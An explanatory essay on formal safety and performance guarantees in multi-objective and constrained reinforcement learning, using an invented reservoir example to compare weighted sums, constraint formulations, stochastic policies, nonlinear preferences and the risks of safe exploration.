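# Formal safety and performance guarantees in multi-objective reinforcement learning

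## What is being guaranteed, and about which policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The standard version has one reward, while multi-objective reinforcement learning has several, to represent goals that may conflict. For example, the operator of a hydroelectric reservoir has to generate power, supply water for irrigation and avoid floods, and a doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives both examples and argues that most real decisions involve conflicting goals.

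A formal guarantee is a statement about the agent's behaviour that comes with a mathematical proof. "The flood probability stays below 2%" has the form of one, but it leaves open whether the limit applies per season or over the life of the dam, whether it holds while the agent is still learning or only afterwards, and whether it holds on the real river or in a model of it. If the operator can choose between a cautious way of running the dam and a productive one, it also leaves open whether the figure holds for both.

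### States, policies and value vectors

The usual model of the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state, for instance a water level and a time of year, and the agent takes an action, such as opening the gates halfway. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it chooses at random according to probabilities it assigns to the actions in that state.

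The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten units of power now and ten more at the next step count as 10 + 9 = 19. Returns vary from run to run, so the value of a policy is its expected return.

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) changes one ingredient: each step yields a vector of rewards, one per objective. Hayes and colleagues write the whole thing as a list of six items, namely the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the probabilities of the starting states, and a reward function with at least two outputs. The value of a policy π is then a vector too:

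V(π) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the expectation and each r is a reward vector.

An invented reservoir, with a single decision per season, makes this concrete. The operator has five settings to choose from.

| Choice | Expected power | Flood probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10 |
| B | 6 | 0.02 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| E | 5 | 0.05 |

If a flood counts as a reward of −1, higher values are better in both columns, and the value vector of A is (10, −0.10).

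One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates E because it has more power (6 against 5) and a lower flood probability (0.02 against 0.05), so an operator has no reason to pick E. No policy in the table dominates any of the other four. Power and flood risk both fall at each step from A to B to D to C, so a gain on one objective means a loss on the other. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of policies that no other policy dominates. Among deterministic choices, those policies are A, B, C and D.

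The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an operator who tosses a fair coin between B and C averages 4 units of power at a flood probability of 0.01, which beats D. Memory can matter too. With a single reward, policies that depend only on the current state are good enough (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026, *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). With several objectives, Hayes and colleagues note that it can help to condition on the rewards collected so far. For example, an operator who has already had a good year for power can be more cautious in autumn. Such policies still fit the definition above if the running total is treated as part of the state.

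Choosing one point on the Pareto front requires deciding how much each objective matters. A scalarization is a function that turns the vector of objective values into one number to optimise. The simplest is a weighted sum, which has defects when objectives conflict.

### Why safety researchers took up vector rewards

Part of the interest in multi-objective methods comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. An agent trained on one reward depends heavily on that reward being right. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on aligning AI with the values of many different people, starts from the problem that if the reward leaves something out, the agent may learn behaviour far from what the designers intended. Giving each aspect of the task its own entry in the reward vector may produce behaviour that is hard or impossible to specify with a single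 number.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising one reward suffices for intelligence of every kind. They pointed out that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of goals, and that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the single reward is the special case, since it is a vector of length one. They added that some preferences have no scalar form, such as the lexicographic ordering "first avoid floods, and use power only to break ties". They also argued that building a general artificial intelligence around one scalar reward greatly increases the likelihood of bad outcomes once people deploy it.

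Hayes and colleagues give more everyday reasons for keeping objectives separate. If a household robot smashes a vase, an agent with one blended reward can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower, while an agent with separate objectives can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then see whether the agent misjudged the risk to the dog or the designers gave that risk too much weight. Separate objectives also let the people who live with the result choose the trade-off, instead of the engineer who writes the reward, and change it later without retraining the agent.

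Sceptics can object, largely correctly, that once someone fixes the scalarization, the agent is back to maximising one number. Hayes and colleagues agree that a known scalarization gives a complete ranking of policies. People can still inspect the vector and change the function that combines its entries, which helps with oversight but does not bound the probability of a flood.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) states that making safety one more objective does not in general guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on the preference or the scalarization. In the reservoir example, if the agent maximises power minus w times the flood probability, policy A scores 10 − 0.10w and policy B scores 6 − 0.02w, so A wins whenever w is below 50. An engineer who sets w to 40, thinking it a stern penalty, gets a system that floods the valley one season in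 ten. This happens even though the vector and the optimisation are correct, because nobody stated a limit on the flood probability.

### From objectives to constraints

A safety constraint states the limit. It caps a cost, or the probability of a bad event, and every acceptable policy must respect the cap however much reward it would gain by breaking it. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision process in which the agent maximises reward subject to limits on expected costs. Li and colleagues combine this with several objectives:

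maximise V₁(π), …, Vₘ(π) subject to Cⱼ(π) ≤ τⱼ for every constraint j

where Cⱼ(π) is the expected total of cost j under the policy and τⱼ is its limit.

With a flood limit of 0.02, the operator may use B, C or D. The safe Pareto front is the Pareto front computed only among policies that satisfy the constraints. Li and colleagues warn that deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary front does not always produce the safe front. It does in the reservoir example because flood risk is itself an objective. An unsafe policy has a higher flood probability than any safe one, so it can never dominate a safe policy. But if power were the only objective and flood risk purely a constraint, the ordinary front would contain only A. Deleting A would leave nothing, although B is a valid answer.

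Much of the theory changes variables from the policy to its occupancy measure, which is how often, in expectation, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected rewards and expected costs are then sums, with each reward or cost multiplied by how often the policy incurs it. The reservoir has one state and one decision, so the occupancy measure is the list of probabilities of A to E. The coin toss between B and C has the measure (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and its expected power is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Because the sums are linear in the occupancy measure, standard optimisation methods can handle a problem that looks awkward in terms of policies.

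### Sorting the guarantees

A safety guarantee keeps the risk of a bad event below a limit. A performance guarantee ensures that returns reach some level, such as that of a baseline policy already in use, or come close to the best that any permitted policy could achieve. Neither kind implies the other. For example, Choice C meets every possible flood limit but produces only a fifth of A's power. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the two kinds in separate columns, and many of the algorithms in its table have a safety guarantee but no claim of near-optimality. Four further questions largely determine how useful a guarantee is.

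**Does the guarantee cover training, or only deployment?** An agent that learns on the real river runs many policies before it settles on one, and a theorem about the final policy does not cover the others. Wachi and colleagues note whether each algorithm has a guarantee during training. Of those they list that learn by interaction under an expected-cost limit, only DOPE does. Several have a guarantee only after convergence, and popular ones such as constrained policy optimization have neither. Agents that learn from recorded data avoid this problem because they don't act on the river during training, but the policy they produce still has to be safe when it runs.

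**Does it bound an average, a probability or every run?** Wachi and colleagues collect seven common ways to write a safety constraint, which differ more than their notation suggests. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A car that meets this limit on average can still strand its driver on some trips, and charge left over on other days doesn't help the stranded driver.

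*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of damage, but by a short calculation, the random policy exceeds 5 in about a third of its runs and exceeds 10 in about 13% of them.

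Multi-objective work has its own version of this distinction. One can apply the scalarization u to the average returns, u(E[R]), or apply it to each run's returns and then average, E[u(R)]. The two are equal when u is a weighted sum, but with other functions they can lead to different policies. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is relaxed, an early day makes up for a late one, so the average matters. If every late arrival brings a fine, each day counts separately. Each run likewise counts separately for people living below a dam.

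A limit on the expected number of floods also limits the probability of a flood, because the probability of at least one flood is never larger than the expected number. If B runs for ten independent seasons, the expected number is 0.2 and the probability of at least one flood is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relationship by assigning a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step, over the T + 1 steps of a run. Without discounting, the costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ.

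A policy that meets the cost limit also meets the probability limit, but the reverse does not hold. If a policy has a 2% chance of a run with ten floods and otherwise causes none, it meets a probability limit of 0.02, but its expected count is 0.2 and it fails the cost test. Goodall and colleagues point out that when costs are discounted, a policy can also reduce its cost by pushing violations far into the future, without becoming safe. At γ = 0.9, a flood that is certain to happen 44 steps from now adds less than 0.01 to the discounted cost.

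Limits that hold on every run avoid these problems but reduce performance. In the reservoir example, requiring that no flood ever occur leaves only policy C, which produces 2 units of power.

**Does the guarantee assume a known model, or hold with a confidence level?** If the transition probabilities are known exactly, a proof can give a definite number. If the agent estimates them from data, the data may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee can at best hold with probability 1 − δ, the confidence level. Goodall and colleagues make a similar distinction for shields, which are components that block unsafe actions. Exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics allows hard guarantees, whereas a learned model gives high-confidence or merely calibrated ones.

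The confidence level and the safety limit are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. In the guarantee "flood probability at most 0.02, with confidence 0.95", the 0.02 limits how likely the river is to flood. The confidence level allows up to a 0.05 chance that the sample was misleading and the true flood probability is higher, with no stated bound on how much higher. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually careful to separate the two. Its theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy selected during training has an expected cost within the limit, although individual runs may still exceed it.

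A guarantee may cover one policy or a whole set. Often the operator does not know in advance which trade-off the local council will want. Hayes and colleagues recommend learning a set of policies in such cases and letting people choose afterwards. The guarantee then has to hold for whichever policy they choose, and certifying each policy separately may not be enough. If ten policies each have a certificate at confidence 0.95, and nothing more is known about how the errors relate, the confidence that all ten certificates are right may be as low as 0.5. A certificate for one policy is also weak evidence about a neighbouring policy on the Pareto front, which may take different actions in the states where floods begin.

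Li and colleagues claim "zero constraint violation" throughout learning. With high probability, their theorem covers every policy the agent executes, including during training. But the constraint is on expected cost, so it doesn't rule out accidents. Under a limit of 0.02, a reservoir agent that ran B for a century would cause two floods on average and still have zero violations. The basic versions of their two algorithms also need a strictly safe policy with known costs before they begin. One of the algorithms explores first and can then compute a safe policy for any preference among the objectives. The paper also bounds the gap to the best safe policy, as measured by its scalarization. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

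### Three kinds of unexpected event

Whether a guarantee survives the unexpected depends on what "unexpected" means, and the word covers three quite different situations.

The mildest case is an improbable outcome that the model includes. The operator runs B and the valley floods, which happens in about one season in fifty according to the table. The flood may be a disaster, but the guarantee still holds because the proof accounted for it. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable would need a stricter limit, or one that applies to every run.

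A change in the model's probabilities is worse. Suppose the climate turns wetter and B's flood probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The states and actions stay the same, but the proof used probabilities that are no longer correct. Some methods prepare for this by requiring the guarantee to hold for every set of transition probabilities in a collection called the uncertainty set. If that collection allows for 0.04, the method rejects B from the start under a limit of 0.02, and the operator generates less power in all the years when the climate does not change. Such a change can also be hard to recognise. If B's flood probability were still 0.02, the probability of two or more floods in ten seasons would be about 0.016. Seeing that many floods is therefore good reason to suspect the model, though they could still be bad luck.

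When only preferences change, Hayes and colleagues treat the decision process as stationary. If the council decides that it now cares more about power, for example, the river has not changed, and an agent with a suitable set of policies can switch to a different one.

Lastly, something can happen that the model does not contain, such as a landslide into the lake or a gate that jams halfway while the sensor reports it closed. The model has no state for such an event, so a proof about the model does not cover it. A larger uncertainty set does not help if it only varies the probabilities of transitions between existing states. The model may also lack an objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that keeps total pollution low across part of a city, but is later found to leave high levels around a school. The controller's rewards did not distinguish the school from any other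 street. They propose splitting pollution into two objectives and learning again.

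## Why do conflicting objectives make guarantees harder?

With a single reward, every policy has one value, and a performance guarantee can bound how far that value falls below the highest. But in the reservoir example, none of the value vectors of A, B, C and D is the highest. Researchers must therefore define what counts as optimal before they can prove that a policy is close to it. They usually use a weighted sum, which is poorly suited to safety limits.

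### A weight is not a limit

Suppose the agent maximises power minus w times the flood probability. The five choices then score as follows.

| Choice | w = 40 | w = 50 | w = 100 | w = 200 | w = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| B | 5.2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3.1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 | −10 |

A scores highest when w is below 50, B when it is between 50 and 200, and C when it is above 200. Raising w from 60 to 190 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 49 to 51 cuts the flood probability by a factor of five. This means an engineer cannot infer a safety limit from the weight. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about performance, noting that doubling the weight on power need not double the power. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) adds that tuning the weights can be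 as hard as solving the learning problem.

The weights needed to reproduce a constraint also depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the engineer sets w to 60 and the agent chooses B. New measurements then put B's flood probability at 0.04 instead of 0.02, with the other rows unchanged. B's score drops to 3.6 while A still scores 4, so the agent responds to evidence of a higher flood risk by switching to A, where the flood probability is 0.10. Under an explicit limit of 0.02, an agent choosing among the five settings would have moved to D.

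No weight ever selects D. If the operator needs a fixed setting with a flood probability of at most 0.01, D is the right choice and produces 3.5 units of power. But as the weight changes, the weighted sum switches directly from B to C, which produces only 2 units. On a plot of power against flood probability, D lies below the straight line from B to C, and weighted sums only find points on the convex hull, the outer edge of the plot.

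*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the objectives selects the plan people would probably want. A taxi has three time slots and can complete three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. For the balanced plan to score at least as high as three rides in the first neighbourhood, the second neighbourhood's weight must be at least twice the first's. For it to score at least as high as two rides in the second, the second's weight must be no larger than the first's. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

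### Optimal policies that toss coins

If the permitted flood probability is 0.05, the best fixed setting is B, which produces 6 units of power. E has a flood probability of 0.05 but produces only 5 units. An operator can get more power on average by choosing A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise. The flood probability is then 0.375 × 0.10 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.05, which is at the limit, and the expected power is 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6 = 7.5 units.

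Setting the weight w to 50 proves that 7.5 is the maximum. At this weight no choice scores above 5, so no mixture does either. Any policy's power is therefore at most 5 plus 50 times its flood probability, which under the limit is at most 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. In optimisation terms, the constrained problem has no duality gap, so the best weight gives its exact optimal value.

However, it does not yield the policy, because no fixed weight singles out the mixture of A and B. At w = 50, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 5, so the agent could choose A alone, which has twice the permitted flood probability. At w = 200, B, C and every mixture of them also tie, and at every other weight the agent picks a single setting.

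Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same failure with a patrolling robot. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place between them. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves allowed at each point. If it maximises a weighted reward, it either stays in one region forever or spends half its time in the middle, depending on the weights, and both violate the requirements. At the one critical setting of the weights, every policy earns the same reward.

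In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weights turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but some constrained MDPs have only stochastic ones. They note an exception for limits close to the highest or lowest achievable cost, where one reward dominates. In the reservoir example, weights also happen to work for a limit of exactly 0.02, because B meets it exactly and is optimal for a wide range of weights.

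An agent that must meet several requirements at once may also have to randomise. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) describes a system with two targets and three actions. One action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never the second, another reaches the second with probability 0.8 and never the first, and the last reaches each with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent must reach the first target with probability at least 0.55 and the second with probability at least 0.25. No single action meets both requirements, but choosing the first or last action with equal probability does. The paper also shows that more complicated requirements, such as "every request eventually gets a response", may call for a strategy with memory as well.

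### Training that never settles

Many constrained learning algorithms adjust the weight during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when it doesn't. In the reservoir, the agent runs A while the weight is under 50. Floods exceed the limit, so the weight rises past 50 and the agent switches to B. Floods then fall below the limit, the weight drops back under 50, and the agent returns to A. Over time it spends about 37.5% of its seasons on A, so the average is right. But anyone who stops training and keeps the current policy gets either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which gives up 1.5 units of power.

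Moskovitz and colleagues observed this in a simulated walker that had to keep its height below a threshold. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. They prove that a modified update, which doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, makes the final policy converge, not just the average. Both the policy and the weight need the modification, since applying it to only one can leave the cycle in place.

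Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the switching as part of the deployed system. Their agent learns a good policy for every weight and keeps updating the weight while it operates, so the weight records how far past costs have exceeded the limit. They assume that some policy keeps costs strictly below the limits, that rewards are bounded and that the agent's measurements are unbiased. Under these assumptions, they prove that long-run average costs meet the limits with probability one and that the loss in reward is at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size of the weight update and B bounds how far a single measurement can be from its limit.

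The theorem's long-run guarantee is correct for the reservoir with η at either 1 or 100, but not much use in either case. With η = 1, the bound on lost power is about 0.45 units, which is acceptable. However, the published algorithm starts from a weight of zero, and under A the weight rises by only 0.05 per season on average, so the operator would run A for roughly a thousand seasons before the weight reached 50. Setting η to 100 shortens the wait to about ten seasons but raises the bound to 45 units, more than four times what the dam can produce.

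### Who bears the average?

The mixture of A and B meets the limit only on average, before the operator draws. In a season when the operator draws A, people living below the dam face a flood probability of 0.10. If the operator draws once and keeps the result for ten seasons, the expected number of floods before the draw is still 0.5, the same as with a fresh draw every season. But once the draw is made, the probability of at least one flood over the ten seasons is 0.65 under A and 0.18 under B.

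Hayes and colleagues reject random policies in some cases. They write that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that nobody should consider a dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir onto a town, even if its other outcomes are optimal.

I don't think this objection always holds, because the river is random too. E is a fixed setting with a flood probability of 0.05. A resident who never learns the result of the draw faces the same risk under the mixture as under E, and the mixture produces 50% more power. The objection is stronger when people can see the draw, or when one of the settings in the mixture would be unacceptable by itself. Replacing the coin with a timetable doesn't help much either. Running A in three seasons out of every eight gives the same averages, but the residents then know in advance which three seasons carry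 double the permitted risk.

### The safe front needs its own computation

With power as the only objective, the ordinary Pareto front omits B, the best safe choice at a limit of 0.02, because A dominates it. Adding objectives doesn't necessarily fix this. If irrigation is a second objective and A supplies at least as much irrigation water as B, A still dominates B, and the front omits B even if it is the policy the operator should use.

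Making flood probability another objective solves this only if the algorithm keeps the entire front. When random policies are allowed, the front contains infinitely many points, so algorithms usually store the corners, here A, B and C, and build the rest by mixing them. If an engineer deletes A because it exceeds a flood limit of 0.05, the remaining mixtures of B and C produce at most 6 units. The true safe front reaches 7.5 units because it includes safe mixtures that contain A. The 0.375 mixture is a corner of the safe front but not of the ordinary one.

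The safety limit also changes the benchmark for performance. At a limit of 0.02, an operator producing 6 units has achieved the best safe output, even though an unconstrained dam could produce 10. Li and colleagues measure each objective against its best value among safe policies, using a function called the smooth Tchebycheff scalarization. The agent doesn't know those best values in advance, so it has to solve an extra constrained learning problem for each objective while staying safe.

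Li and colleagues prove that the value vectors of safe policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, and use this to show that their scalarization can reach every point on the safe front. The proof requires stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. They leave deterministic policies to future work, so an operator who needs one cannot rely on this result.

### Utility of the average, or average utility?

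Many preferences aren't weighted sums. For example, a council may want "at most one flood in ten seasons", which is a threshold. When a utility function u represents such a preference, it matters whether u applies to the average returns or to the returns of each run. Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR).

Under A, the expected number of floods in ten seasons is exactly one, so A passes the council's test on average. When the test is applied to each ten-season run instead, A fails about 26% of the time and B fails 1.6% of the time. If a run scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing, its expected score is the probability of passing, so a guarantee on expected utility can apply to the single decade that people in the valley will live through. A guarantee on the utility of the average is better suited to someone who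 owns a hundred dams.

Which policy is best can depend on how the safety limit is defined. An operator could run A until the first flood and C from then on. No run would have more than one flood, and the expected power over ten seasons would be about 72 units, compared with 60 for running B throughout. By the council's test, this policy beats B on both safety and power. But it causes 0.65 floods per decade on average, against 0.2 for B, so whether it is safer depends on which limit the council meant.

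Judging each run separately doesn't guarantee caution either. Suppose a season's score is the power it produces if the valley stays dry and zero if it floods, and that each setting always produces its expected power. Setting A then averages 10 × 0.9 = 9 and B averages 6 × 0.98 = 5.88, so A scores highest even though it is the riskiest setting in the table. A safety limit has to be built into u or stated separately.

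Conflicting objectives make proofs harder mainly because the best decision can depend on rewards already collected. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into its immediate reward and the value of what follows. Hayes and colleagues explain that a nonlinear u does not split this way. Peng and colleagues give an example in which utility is the product of two objectives. Considering only future rewards, a future worth (1, 1) beats one worth (10, 0), because the products are 1 and 0. But for an agent that has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second future is better.

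A guarantee for one criterion doesn't carry over to the other. When u is concave, meaning that it rewards balance or penalizes risk, the average utility is never higher than the utility of the average. Peng and colleagues note that a policy can even maximize the utility of the average while its average utility is zero. For example, a policy that delivers either 10 units of power and no irrigation or the reverse, with equal probability, averages 5 units of each, but every season either power users or irrigation users get nothing.

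Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third option, which is to apply u at every step and add up the results. All three options are equivalent when u is linear. Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem may need all three at once. In their example, a firm assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances, and harm rises along an S-shaped curve whose midpoint is a dose of 25 for one day and 400 for a month.

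Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker receives a dose of 17.5 per day on the worst task. That is below the daily mark but adds up to 525 over thirty days, well above the monthly one. If the others take turns to reduce that total, they receive 28 or 56 on those days, above the daily mark. So a schedule that looks safe by the day can be harmful by the month, and a proof about one timescale does not cover the others. Mertens and colleagues say that existing methods do not optimise for several timescales at once.

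### What can be proved for nonlinear preferences

Peng and colleagues provide one of the first worst-case guarantees for expected utility. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, restores a form of the Bellman equation by choosing each action based on the current state, the rewards collected so far and the number of steps left. Because the collected rewards can take infinitely many values, the algorithm rounds them down to a grid. It then works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each combination of state, rounded rewards and steps left.

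The theorem guarantees that, with a fine enough grid, the resulting policy's expected utility is within any chosen error ε of the best possible. It assumes that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and that the rewards are bounded and fixed for each state and action. It also assumes that the utility is smooth, so that a small change in total reward cannot cause a large jump in utility.

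A modeller can often represent floods and thresholds even though the last two conditions seem to exclude them. A flood can be a state that the river enters by chance, with the damage recorded there. Without discounting, the flood count is always a whole number, so a score that falls steadily from 1 at one flood to 0 at two matches the council's threshold on every possible run.

The growth in computation with the number of objectives is harder to avoid. For d objectives and T steps, the grid has about (d·T²/δ)^d points, where δ is how much the total reward can change before utility changes by ε. With ten steps and δ = 0.1, the grid has 4 million points for two objectives and 27 billion for three, and the algorithm repeats the computation for every state.

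The experiments used a much coarser grid than the theorem requires. On a taxi task with five groups of passengers, the method scored 2.31 on a measure of balance, against 1.18 for the best alternative and zero for a weighted sum. In a game that steeply penalized damage beyond a threshold, it scored 3.4, against about 1.4 for the best alternative. But with two groups of passengers and a utility equal to the worse-served group's total, it scored 3.0, while a simple method that switches between single-objective policies scored about 4.1. The test environments had no random transitions, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare accidents.

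A second theorem does not assume a known model and holds with a chosen confidence level. But the learning algorithm needs the best achievable utility as an input, and it explores by choosing the action it has tried least. On a real river, that would mean running A as often as C. Both theorems guarantee only performance as measured by the utility function, so a near-optimal policy will cause floods if that function gives too little weight to avoiding them.

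Optimising the utility of the average is also statistically difficult, because putting a noisy estimate of the average into a curved utility function gives a result that is wrong in a consistent direction, even when the estimate itself is unbiased. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to sample so that this bias has little effect. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε then grows in proportion to 1/ε², as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so halving the error takes about four times the data. Earlier methods of the same type needed considerably more.

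### How much reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning?

One could argue that most of these difficulties come from avoidable choices in how the problem is set up. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that if preferences are linear, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the single reward w·r. The existing theorems about convergence and error then apply. If stochastic policies are also acceptable, missing D doesn't matter, since a coin toss between B and C gives more power at the same risk. Hayes and colleagues make the broader claim that, with stochastic policies, mixtures of the policies found by weighted sums can reach an optimum for any increasing utility of the average, including nonlinear ones.

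I find this reply convincing when its conditions hold. If a flood is as bad for the operator as losing 100 units of power and harms nobody else, then w = 100 describes the problem correctly, B is the answer, and multi-objective theory adds nothing. Even a limit on average cost is not hard to handle when the model is known. Expected power and flood probability are linear in the occupancy measure, so a standard linear program can find the 0.375 mixture without searching for weights.

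Linearity also makes some guarantees easier to prove. If two policies each meet a limit on expected cost, so does any policy that picks one of them at random at the start of a run. Proofs for the corners of the safe front therefore cover everything in between. However, Etessami and colleagues construct systems with only two goals in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, and certifying each corner from data would take extra test runs.

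The reply does not apply to the council that wants at most one flood per decade, because that limit concerns single runs. It also does not help an operator who must commit to a fixed setting, because that operator cannot use the coin toss that made D unnecessary.

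## How does exploration lead an agent into danger?

An agent that does not know what its actions do has to explore by trying some of them. The policies on a Pareto front behave differently from one another, so learning all of them takes more exploration than learning one. Delgrange, Reymond and colleagues (2023) point out in *WAE-PCN* that this extra exploration means visiting more of the state space, which raises the chance of entering a dangerous part of it.

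Suppose the reservoir agent runs each of its five settings for 100 seasons. The expected number of floods is 10 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 5 = 18, and 15 of them come from A and E, the two settings whose flood probability exceeds a limit of 0.02. E is not on the front, but the agent can only find that out by trying it. An agent that compared only B and C would cause two floods on average. A hundred seasons is also too few to tell B's flood probability of 0.02 from D's 0.01. The agent would have to run B and D for about 1,200 seasons each, causing about 36 floods, for the gap to reach two standard errors.

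If the operator decides every day instead of once a season, the policies also lead to different states. A productive policy might keep the lake high to give the turbines plenty of water, while a cautious one keeps it low. An agent that learns only the cautious policy may never see the lake nearly full, but one that learns the whole front has to find out how to act in that state, including which gate settings are dangerous.

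### Small risks add up

Suppose each episode (one complete run of the task) carries a 0.1% risk of disaster. The probability of at least one disaster in 1,000 episodes is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agent explores separately for ten preferences, with 1,000 episodes for each, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 1 in 22,000.

This calculation assumes that episodes are independent, meaning that the risk of the next episode is still 0.1% however many have gone well. The assumption fails if one hidden flaw, such as a cracked gate, determines the outcome of every episode. In that case the total risk could be as low as 0.1%. Without any assumption about how the episodes relate, the only general upper bound is the sum of the individual risks. Keeping the total below 5% over 10,000 episodes would then require a risk of at most 5 in a million per episode.

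Exploring once for all ten preferences helps, but 1,000 shared episodes still carry the 63% risk. To explore safely, the agent has to lower the risk of each episode before learning what is dangerous.

### When the last action is too late

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) defines a state as irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to an unsafe state. The irrecoverable state itself may look harmless.

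For example, suppose the dam overflows when the lake rises above level 10. The spring melt lasts three days and adds 3 units of water a day, while fully open gates release only 1 unit a day. The lake rises by at least 6 units during the melt, so any starting level above 4 is irrecoverable. If the melt starts at level 5 and the operator opens the gates fully at once, the lake reaches 7 after one day and 9 after two. A safety check that looks one day ahead blocks nothing until the third morning, when every gate setting leads to an overflow. The operator could only have prevented the overflow by lowering the lake before the melt.

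Honari and colleagues assume that failure follows within a fixed number of steps, H*, after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. This matters because the agent can go on collecting rewards until the failure happens. To make the detour unprofitable, they use a penalty C from earlier work, which must satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. The proof charges C at every step from the failure onwards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 10, C must exceed 3.7 if failure follows within three steps, 18.7 if it follows within ten, and about 1,000 if it can take 44. A designer who underestimates the delay may therefore set a penalty that is far too small.

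Their algorithm treats reward and safety as two objectives and combines them into one modified reward. A neural network called the safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the current policy will fail, and the algorithm shrinks positive rewards as this estimate rises. If the weight on the estimate satisfies a certain inequality, the optimal policy for the modified reward ranks every safe action above every unsafe one.

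The theorem assumes that safety violations are deterministic, meaning each state is either always a failure or never one. Its proof compares actions after which the agent can stay safe forever with actions that make failure certain. Setting B floods the valley in 2% of seasons, so it is neither kind of action, and the theorem cannot be used to judge whether B is safer than A.

The theorem also covers only the agent's final policy. In seven simulated robot tasks, including one in which a robot hand crushes an egg if it presses too hard, the method failed less often than six others in most cases. But it still failed during training, and it stored those failures to train the safety critic. Settings too aggressive for the theorem to apply led to fewer violations in one task and more in another, so the theorem's condition was a poor guide to how many violations training would cause.

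### Why experience alone is not enough

Suppose two valleys are identical except that setting A produces 10 units of power in one and destroys the dam in the other. If the operators run only B, C and D, the records from both valleys follow the same probabilities, so the operators can't use them to tell the valleys apart, however long they collect data.

A learning algorithm must therefore have the same probability of trying A during training in both valleys. Trying A destroys the second dam, so to keep that risk within 0.02, the algorithm can try A with probability at most 0.02. This limit also applies in the first valley, where A is the most productive setting. An algorithm that is guaranteed to be safe in every possible environment thus has to give up most of its chance of discovering A.

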